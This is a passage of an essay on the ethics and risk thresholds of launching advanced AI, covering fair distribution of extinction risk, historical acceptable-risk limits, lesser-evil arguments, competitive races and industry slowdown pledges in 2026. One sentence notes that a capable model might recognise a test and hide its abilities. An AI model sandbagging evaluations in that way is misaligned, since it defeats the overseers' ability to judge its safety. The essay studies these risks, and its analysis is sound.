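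Equal chances might also make an unequal outcome less unfair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave this open and show that their principle can allow for it. Teresa would then ask whether an outcome with one sighted and one severely impaired child, where both had a fair chance, is better than an outcome with two considerably impaired children. The fairness of the chances could decide the choice between two eye medicines, but it is hard to believe that it could make up for 7.95 billion deaths. They also mention Otsuka's suggestion that objective chances may do more for fairness than chances that merely reflect our ignorance. If an AI's treatment killed people with certain genes, their chances would merely reflect our ignorance, and so might do less for fairness.

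A lottery also raises a problem of timing. After the developer draws the names but before anyone dies, 97% of people face certain death, so chances are no longer equal. If fairness requires equal chances, the developer should presumably keep redrawing. *Assessing risky social situations* reports this objection and Epstein and Segal's reply that a fair decision may take the past into account, so one fair draw is enough. This reply works well for a prize, but it would be a strange justification to give seven billion people who were about to die.

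### Why fairness and avoiding catastrophe conflict

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a wish to spread risks fairly conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose there are two people, and one policy means certain death for a named person and safety for the other, while a second policy gives each an independent 50% risk of death. Both policies mean one expected death, but the second seems fairer.

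If the risks are independent, the fair policy has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing both. Half the time, it results in one death, as the unfair policy always does. The rest of the time, it replaces that one death with an equal chance of no deaths or two. A planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and prefers the fair policy, must therefore prefer an equal chance of no deaths or two to one certain death. People who especially want to avoid catastrophes prefer the one certain death.

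The same holds for any number of people. If the planner always prefers to even out independent risks, each additional death must count for a little less than the one before it. The planner will then prefer a 32% chance that all 8.2 billion people die to the near-certainty that 2.6 billion die, so a consistent preference for fairness means choosing the gamble on extinction. Someone who thinks the last billion deaths are worse than the first billion, because nobody would be left afterwards, has to accept some unfairness in how risks fall on individuals.

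A way out is to stop judging outcomes only by the number of deaths. A planner who also thinks it bad when some people never had a chance can prefer equal risks for that reason and still be especially keen to avoid extinction. This seems the natural response, though it means giving up Harsanyi's theorem, on which the planner adds up people's expected utilities. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, list the tension between equal chances and equal outcomes among the theorem's serious drawbacks.

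### Who has the strongest complaint?

Even when everyone shares a risk, people can have competing complaints about when it is taken, and Bostrom's formula shows roughly how large those complaints are. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching immediately gives everyone about 700 expected years. A young woman with 60 ordinary years left would do best if the launch came in nearly 15 years, which would give her about 850 expected years, 150 more than an immediate launch. But if everyone waited until then, a man with ten years left would have only about 250 expected years, about 450 fewer than with an immediate launch.

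If these two were the only people, a contractualist who measured complaints in expected life-years would launch after 2.7 years, at a 44% risk. Each of them could then expect about 93 fewer years of life than if the launch came on their own best date. But some people have only weeks to live, and they would lose nearly all of the 700 years if the launch came later than that. Even a newborn would lose only about 200 years from an immediate launch. On these figures, the dying always have the strongest complaint, so a contractualist should launch at once, at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

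Each month of delay poses the choice in Frick's mine on a larger scale. About 5.2 million people will die of ordinary causes in the next month, and an immediate launch would give each of them a 50% chance of a long life, or 2.6 million lives saved on average. Waiting a month would cut everyone else's risk by about 0.2 percentage points and prevent 17.5 million expected deaths, nearly seven for each life lost by waiting. Frick would rescue Jones if two others died as a result but not if twenty did, so it isn't clear whether he should favor launching or waiting when the ratio is about seven to one.

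These results depend on measuring complaints in life-years, which makes missing a possible 1,400 years much worse than losing 60 ordinary ones. But the young woman will have lived only twenty years if the launch kills her, while the man will have lived eighty if he dies waiting for it. Many people would think this alone makes her complaint stronger. (The developer would also have killed her, but only failed to save him.) So we need to know how a person's age should affect the strength of their claim.

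### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that the claims of the worst off favour an earlier launch. His argument relies on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike a contractualist, a prioritarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, but gives more weight to those of people who are worse off. Bostrom compares this with handing out a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person would probably get more good out of it than a rich one. But even if the rich person needed it just as much, perhaps to get a taxi home, it would be better for the poor person to have it.

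An earlier launch would generally suit the old, the sick and the poor best, so giving them extra weight brings the date forward. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, which might suggest they would prefer a later date. He notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and that the difference in age offsets only part of this gap.

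Bostrom then asks whether length of life should affect who counts as badly off. The old are worse off if we count the years people have left, which strengthens the case for hurrying, but the young are worse off if we count the years people have already lived. He rejects the second measure using the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at thirty. There is one dose of a drug that would let either live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

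He finds it more plausible to consider how long each person's whole life would be without AI. In rich countries this again gives extra weight to older people, because the young can expect decades of medical progress to lengthen their lives. He roughly extrapolates that people now around eighty will have the shortest lives overall. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and he doesn't claim to know which age groups would get extra weight.

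The best reply on behalf of the young is the "full cup" view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy. On this view, an eighty-year-old has little to lose from a launch and little to gain from extra years, though he could still benefit from a better quality of life. A twenty-year-old who would otherwise almost certainly reach seventy loses about 25 years on average from a launch with a 50% risk of death. She also counts as worse off than the eighty-year-old, since she might never reach seventy, so a prioritarian gives her loss more weight.

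Bostrom again answers that this view confuses old age with its usual hardships. He thinks old people would have as much to look forward to as children do if they were restored to youth among friends who could also expect to live for centuries. He adds that the hospital patients in the 1998 study who refused to trade away much of their remaining time were even less willing to do so a year later. He also distinguishes the full cup from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that people who die before a normal age have missed out on their fair share. If it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500 as well.

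This is a good answer to the claim that later years are worthless, but it deals less well with the priority of the young. Someone can value their five-hundredth year and still think that a person who dies at five is worse off than one who dies at eighty-five. Bostrom's preferred measure gives people priority according to how long they would live without AI. But a failed launch changes who is worst off, because the shortest lives would then belong to the children it killed, most of whom would have lived for decades without the launch.

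An early launch endangers the child, unlike in the drug example, where both people would die at thirty without treatment and treating one doesn't endanger the other. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, waiting ten years cuts a five-year-old's chance of being killed by the launch to 30%, but most people who are now eighty will be dead by then. If we give priority to whoever would have the shortest life in the outcome that actually occurs, the child has a strong claim to the ten-year delay, even though the eighty-year-old has far less time to wait.

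## How high a risk has been thought acceptable

The launches in Bostrom's worked case carry at least a 32% risk of killing everyone. Scientists and safety regulators have set limits on risks to the public that are thousands or millions of times lower. The most famous limit on the risk of human extinction, about three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article.

### Three in a million

J. Robert Oppenheimer told the physicist Arthur Compton about the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make hydrogen in the sea or nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing heat that set off more fusion until the whole planet burned. Compton later described the conversation to the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote about it in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. Compton told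 her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had proved higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Accepting a risk of that size seems to conflict with his first remark, which suggests that no risk was worth taking.

Probably no one calculated Compton's figure. The 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compares how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. They found that the losses were always greater, even on extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. This gives a margin of safety but no probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003)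 could find no basis in the report for deriving one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had written that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

Kent still thinks Compton said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's article. That is fairly weak evidence, since many people don't bother to correct magazines. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

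If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The Second World War killed that many people about every six hours, so the limit was not obviously reckless for someone who thought the bomb might decide the war. But Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

### The collider that might have eaten the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, and if it were stable enough it might eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen.

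Two groups of physicists, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar, looked for reassurance that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If such collisions were dangerous, stars would also be turning into strange matter, and astronomers don't see this happening. The groups used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Dar's group gave a main bound of 2 in 100 million. Busza's group gave bounds from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were.

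Kent criticised how the physicists interpreted these numbers. Dar's group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 1 in 500 million per year, so over 500 million years it allows a better than even chance of destroying the Earth. Busza's group first described a bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened their figures and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

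Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about 6 billion. Dar's main bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from Busza's group allows up to 60,000. Kent asked whether a government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thought it clearly would not, and guessed that most people would put the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. If society is averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, so a risk as high as Dar's bound would also be unacceptable.

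The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A 2-in-100-million risk is tiny for any one person, and Kent himself compares it to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But regulators control many dangers that are also tiny for any one person, because they have to consider everyone exposed. A better objection is to Kent's assumption that each extra death counts at least as much as the one before. Keeney showed that someone who consistently prefers to spread independent risks evenly, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, has to reject that assumption.

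Kent's own standard is far stricter. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the yearly risk of a serious accident at a nuclear waste site kept below one in a million, and such an accident might kill about five people. Allowing the same expected deaths from a disaster that kills 6 billion gives

(0.000001 × 5) / 6 billion ≈ 10^−15 per year,

or one in a million billion. Counting 10^17 future lives as well lowers the limit to about 10^−22.

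It is hard to see how evidence could ever establish a risk as low as 10^−15, because any argument that a disaster is that unlikely is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. Kent makes a similar point in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*: even a one-in-a-million probability of error is far from negligible when the whole world is at stake. He answers the objection that his limit is impractical by saying that more research before the experiment could have lowered the bounds a great deal, and that nobody had seriously tried. Even if we reject the limit, his question about the 120 deaths still needs an answer, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with nuclear waste.

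*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) also stresses that none of this means the collider was dangerous. An upper bound is compatible with a true risk of zero, which is what the theory implied. By contrast, people who put the risk from AI at 10% are giving their best estimate, and no theory implies that the true risk is zero.

### What regulators allow

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published general limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

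HSE bases the upper limit on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone would expose each person to 1,000 times the public limit in a single year. Someone exposed to risk at the limit for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of dying from the hazard. The launch would therefore fail the ordinary test for individual risk even if it endangered one person rather than 8.2 billion.

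The limits for individuals are much less useful for very small risks, because they don't distinguish between a risk that each person faces separately and one that could kill everyone at once. Under those limits alone, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction every year would be broadly acceptable.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

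Extending it to billions of deaths is far more doubtful. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8.2 billion people would be one in 820 billion per year. Kent started from nuclear waste and got a limit about 1,200 times stricter. If larger disasters are worse than their death tolls suggest, both limits are too lax, and we can't tell by how much from the rules for chemical plants. Engineers can also check a one-in-5,000 estimate against records of leaking valves and past explosions, but they have no such records for an event that kills everyone. After a plant explosion, people can investigate and change the rules, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction.

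Even the 50-death criterion is not absolute in practice. When HSE estimated the risks around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded a criterion of this kind. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that HSE does not, as a matter of policy, enforce risk reductions where the only concern is the number of people who might die together. In aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

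### The Faust parameter

The best-known personal limit on acceptable risk from AI is much higher. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 2%. He defines it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

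Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the danger. When pressed for that estimate, he put the chance that the generative AI race will play a central role in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it will play a central role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. Well before the rise of AI, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century from nuclear war, climate change or something else was much higher than 2%. He therefore favoured going ahead with AI research, "with extreme caution".

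On these estimates, AI is about as likely to save humanity as to end it, so survival gives little reason for or against deploying it, and the decision depends on the other benefits. The argument from survival would be stronger if AI were sure to remove the other dangers. If those dangers carried a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction, the higher of Binder's two figures, removing them would offset a 2% risk from AI in about seven years. Aaronson doesn't claim that AI is close to certain to remove them.

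The table applies the figures to today's population of 8.2 billion. The collider figures are upper bounds on the risk, whereas Compton's and Aaronson's are the risks each man was reportedly willing to accept.

| | Risk of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's standard | 10^−15 per year | one every 120,000 years |
| Dar's main bound | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 164 |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | about 25,000 |
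| Busza's weakest bound | 1 in 100,000 over ten years | 82,000 |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 164 million |
| Best launch in Bostrom's worked case | 32% | 2.6 billion |

Aaronson's limit of 2% is nearly 7,000 times Compton's. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means about 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A 2% risk means 20,000 times as many, or about 160 million.

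A Faust parameter is also only one person's attitude. Aaronson may be sincere about the risk he would accept for himself, but his neighbour might accept only 0.01%, or no risk at all.

### Two percent, thirty-five times

A limit has to say what it covers. Häggström's warning about accepting 2% for one release after another rests on simple arithmetic. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives n releases is

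0.98^n.

This first falls below 50% after 35 releases, and it falls to 13% after 100. With several companies each releasing several models a year, 35 releases might take only a few years.

To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. If each did carry that much, a thirty-sixth risky release would push the total above 2%. Someone who accepts a 2% risk in exchange for a great benefit therefore needs to know which release will bring the benefit, and whether the dangerous releases will stop afterwards.

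The calculation is correct only if the risks are independent, and they might not be. Suppose all the companies use the same method of alignment, and there is a 2% chance that it is fatally flawed in a way that would show at the first release. The total risk is then 2% however many models follow, because if humanity survives the first release, the method works. This is too optimistic for AI, because later models are more capable and a method that controls a weak system may fail on a stronger one. The total risk for 35 equally risky releases probably lies between 2% and 51%, depending on how much we can infer from each success about the next release.

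### What AI companies promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the wording let them define these thresholds by estimates of risk or by what their models can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) finds that developers usually do the latter, using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards.

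A typical threshold is the ability to help a non-expert build a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the company has to add protections, such as tighter security, or hold back deployment. The threshold determines when the company must take precautions, but not how likely they must be to work. A company could follow its framework whether it believed the remaining chance of a billion deaths was one in a million or one in ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right danger but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

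*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company doesn't state one in it and only implies one through capability thresholds. The paper recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a level of harm, such as a number of deaths.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also sets no maximum probability of mass fatality. Signatories that develop the most capable models must set measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by capabilities, and justify to the EU's AI Office the level they consider acceptable. They may add estimates of probability. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major jurisdiction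 has decided what failure rate is acceptable even for high-risk AI in ordinary uses such as medicine. It argues that engineers and companies shouldn't make that decision for the public.

### Who has to prove what

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small, rather than critics having to show that it is large. High-hazard industries already work roughly this way, often through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

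Safety engineers normally combine the probability of an accident with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if an AI system has even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The developer's safety case would then fail at any probability above zero, so somebody has to choose a finite limit first.

Proving that a system meets the limit may be harder still. A developer relying on trials alone would need about 150 similar launches without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a launch has less than a 2% risk, and each of them could end the world. So the evidence has to come from tests in safer conditions. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers everything users will ask a model to do, and that people kept finding new abilities in earlier models for months after release. A capable model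 might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if the model already is, which the tests were supposed to establish.

He concludes that developers have utterly failed to meet their burden of proof. The difficulty of proving a system safe doesn't make it any safer, and the developer chose to build it, so a developer can't excuse the failure by replying that the standard is impossible because nobody can prove any new technology safe. A regulator could at least require one group to argue that the system is safe and another to attack that argument. Kent mentions this arrangement for physics experiments. He also wanted acceptable bounds on risk to be agreed well in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

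### The case against any fixed limit

A fixed limit covers only the danger of acting. HSE gives the example of electricity, which exposes people to a yearly risk of death of about one in a million. A rule based only on those deaths would ban electricity, though HSE notes that it saves many more lives than it takes, by lighting homes and running life-support machines.

The objection is stronger when inaction could also be catastrophic. Suppose an AI system had a one-off 0.1% risk of killing everyone when launched. If it didn't, it would end a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. After about four months, the risk avoided would exceed the risk of launching. Compton's limit would still forbid the launch, leaving people with a 3% risk of extinction over the next decade. That would be foolish if the figures were reliable, so a limit with no exceptions is hard to defend. If the launch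 risk were 32%, however, it would take about 128 years for the risk avoided to exceed it.

Kent accepts that benefits matter, and even that a collider might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives. But he points out that someone who appeals to the benefits can no longer call the risk negligible. They have to say how large it is and why it is worth taking, and Brookhaven never made that argument in public. HSE's framework also allows activities in the unacceptable region to continue for "exceptional reasons", though the owner of a chemical plant can only ask for such an exception, not grant it.

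## Comparing with what would happen otherwise

No doctor would give a healthy man a drug with a 40% chance of killing him, but she might give it to a man who had just swallowed a poison that kills 95% of the people who take it. The drug is equally dangerous in both cases, but the poisoned man's baseline, meaning what will happen to him without the drug, is much worse.

A defender of a very dangerous AI launch can argue the same way. Suppose that, if nobody acts, a careless developer will release a system with a 95% chance of killing everyone. A more careful developer has a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone, which would stop the careless developer if it worked. Launching it lowers the risk of extinction by 55 percentage points and expected deaths by about 4.5 billion. This is the strongest defence of a very risky deployment because it needs so few disputed premises. It doesn't depend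 on 1,400-year lives, and people can accept it whether or not they count future generations. Yudkowsky's willingness to accept a 50% chance of a billion deaths relies on this kind of comparison.

A third option can reverse the result. If the careful developer could wait two years and launch a system with a 20% risk, launching today would add 20 percentage points of risk, or about 1.6 billion expected deaths. That is far more than the roughly 124 million people who would die of ordinary causes during the wait.

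Waiting helps only if the careless developer doesn't launch first. If q is the chance that it does, the total risk of waiting is

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.75q,

which is below 40% as long as q is below about 27%. Someone who puts q at 10% should wait, and someone who puts it at 50% should launch today, even if they agree on how dangerous each system is.

| If the careful developer doesn't launch today | Risk of extinction | Effect of launching today at 40% |
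|---|---|---|
| The careless developer launches | 95% | 55 points lower |
| The careful developer waits two years, and q is 50% | 57.5% | 17.5 points lower |
| The careful developer waits two years, and q is 10% | 27.5% | 12.5 points higher |
| Nobody launches for ten years, and other dangers carry a 0.3% yearly risk | 3% over the decade | 37 points higher |

### Which options are real

Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, traces part of the dispute about slowing AI down to disagreements about "what options we have". The options depend on who is choosing. A company can launch, or it can hold back while its rivals launch, but it can't make them wait. The American government could make every American company wait, and an agreement between the United States and China could stop nearly everyone. A company may therefore be right that it has no better option than launching, even when humanity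 has one. In that case, the company has a good argument for a law that binds its rivals, and a weaker one for launching.

What people say about an option can also affect whether it is available. Early in 2026, Haggstrom criticised Dario Amodei of Anthropic for insisting in an essay that pushing forward on AI capabilities was the only option. By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, and several rivals publicly agreed with him. A joint slowdown works only if enough companies expect the others to join, so a company head who says there is no alternative makes a slowdown slightly harder to achieve.

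A developer also shouldn't treat its own future choices as fixed when it sets the baseline. If part of the 95% comes from the chance that it will cut corners next year under commercial pressure, it can lower the baseline by not cutting corners, so it can't use that chance to justify deploying now.

### The lesser evil

Philosophers call the moral version of this argument a lesser-evil justification. It permits an act that would normally be wrong when the act prevents a much greater harm. In a well-known example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he doesn't need the owner's consent. A lesser-evil justification is therefore a possible answer to the objection that nobody agreed to the launch.

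The hiker may break in only if it is necessary to save him and there is no safer means, such as an unlocked barn next door. The damage must also be in proportion to what it prevents, so he may burn a chair but not shoot the owner.

A launch at 40% risk is fairly proportionate if the alternative carries a 95% risk, since it means 3.3 billion expected deaths instead of 7.8 billion. The people it endangers are also the people it might save, which makes it easier to justify than killing one stranger to rescue five others. It is necessary only if the careless developer would otherwise launch and nothing milder would stop it. The hardest requirement to meet is that there be no safer means. Before launching, the developer would have to warn governments, offer its safety methods to its rivals, propose a joint pause, and use whatever time it had before the others caught up. A developer with a two-year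 lead that launched at once would fail this requirement, even if its risk were well below 95%.

The developer may also have helped to create the danger, for example by releasing the products that set off the race. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law published in 1962, lets defendants argue that they chose the lesser evil. But if they caused the emergency through recklessness or negligence, they cannot use this defence against a charge that requires proof only of recklessness or negligence. Suppose a camper recklessly starts a forest fire and then burns down a farm to keep the fire from a town. He may have a defence to a charge of deliberately burning the farm, but he can still be guilty of recklessly destroying it.

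That seems about right morally too. The camper should save the town, because its people shouldn't die for something that was his fault. But he owes the farmer a great deal, and if the fire service is there, it should decide which farm to burn. Being the best firefighter in the district also doesn't entitle him to keep lighting fires. A company that enters the race expecting to argue later that it chose the lesser evil therefore has to justify its decision to enter, which it made when it had more options than it will have at the end.

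### If one company doesn't build it, another will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, including the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit took one villager's bowl, each would plainly harm somebody. Instead, every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover concludes that we should count a share of the harm even when nobody can notice that share. If 10,000 people build a system with a 40% risk of killing everyone, each person's equal share is about 328,000 expected deaths.

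Other people say that someone else would do it anyway. This is a better excuse, because the outcome might really be the same. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the victims still lose their lunch. Glover doesn't think people should refuse to take part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences, but he points to side effects that this excuse leaves out, such as how a refusal influences other people.

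Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how large such effects can be. Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do his research. But when he left in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

Companies are even harder to replace than employees, because each one also affects how fast the others move. Suppose a careful new company would improve everyone's safety practices enough to cut the risk from launch from 40% to 35%, but would also bring the launch forward by a year. If another year of research without the company would have cut the risk to 32%, the company makes the world worse off, because the risk is 35% instead of 32%.

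Even when each developer can truthfully say that someone else would go ahead anyway, the result can be disastrous if they all use that excuse. Suppose three companies are racing, and the launch carries a 45% risk. If any one of them drops out, the other two race with lower standards and the risk is 50%. If all three hold off for two years, it is 20%. Each company can truthfully say that staying in the race lowers the risk by five points, even though the risk is 25 points higher than if all three waited. The "someone else" each company cites is the other two, which are using the same excuse.

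Whether a race of this kind can be stopped depends on what the racers want. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize at all. There are four possible results:

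- In "Safe Harmony" both players pause.
- In "Preemption" both race.
- In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't.
- In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up.

In Preemption and Subversion, someone else will build the system, but in Trust that is true only because both players believe it, and a reliable way for them to check on each other could end the race. The same article notes that politicians who say whoever wins AI wins everything are assuming the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

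### The most optimistic of five

Several developers who all want what is best for the world, and don't care about winning, can still launch too early. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and each must decide whether to publish the result. If even one of them decides that publishing is a good idea, the information becomes public.

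Suppose that launching a system is truly worth −1 on some scale, so that it does more harm than good. Each developer estimates its value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and launches if the estimate comes out above zero. A single developer makes this mistake when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers making independent errors, the chance that at least one launches is

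1 − 0.84^5 = 58%.

Suppose a launch is worth −1, and several developers estimate its value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With ten developers, there is an 82% chance that at least one estimates a positive value and launches. The developer that launches is the one with the most favourable error. Among five developers, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 too high, so the most optimistic developer typically sees the launch as worth +0.16. It can be honest and competent and still be wrong, because developers that overestimate the value are more likely to launch.

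The developers could avoid most of these mistakes by acting together. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five, they would wrongly go ahead only 3% of the time. Averaging their estimates would reduce that to about 1%. A developer that can't consult the others can protect against the curse by requiring a higher estimate before it launches. If each of the five launched only when its estimate was above about +0.83, the chance that any of them wrongly launched would fall back to 16%. This caution wouldn't often block a good launch. If the true value were +1, all five would hold back only about 1.5% of the time.

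Real developers read the same research and train similar models, so their errors are not independent. If they all made exactly the same error, having five developers would be no more dangerous than having one, and averaging their estimates would not help. The curse can also work in reverse if each developer has a veto. If the launch were truly worth +1, at least one of the five would wrongly block it 58% of the time. But at present no AI developer can veto another's launch, so the danger is mostly that one of them launches too soon.

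### What the companies said in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That makes sense if pausing alone would only let a less careful developer launch instead. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, which is when a pause would matter most.

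Many people in the industry then began to ask for a way to slow down together. A statement published in July, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces on his website, says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought that no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

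Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in effect argues for the third option. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

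Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed him. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected the proposal and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. So the option the companies said they wanted was still unavailable, but company heads could no longer say that all their American rivals opposed it.

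Sceptics pointed to Anthropic's own AI development while it was asking for rules to bind everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that, according to one group, the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic was therefore helping to make the rules it wanted necessary. That doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite, since someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

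At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says the company continued its smaller-scale research and promised a longer delay if its security work wasn't good enough by January. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. If Anthropic can delay by even six weeks on its own, then it is possible for a company to slow down without its competitors doing the same.

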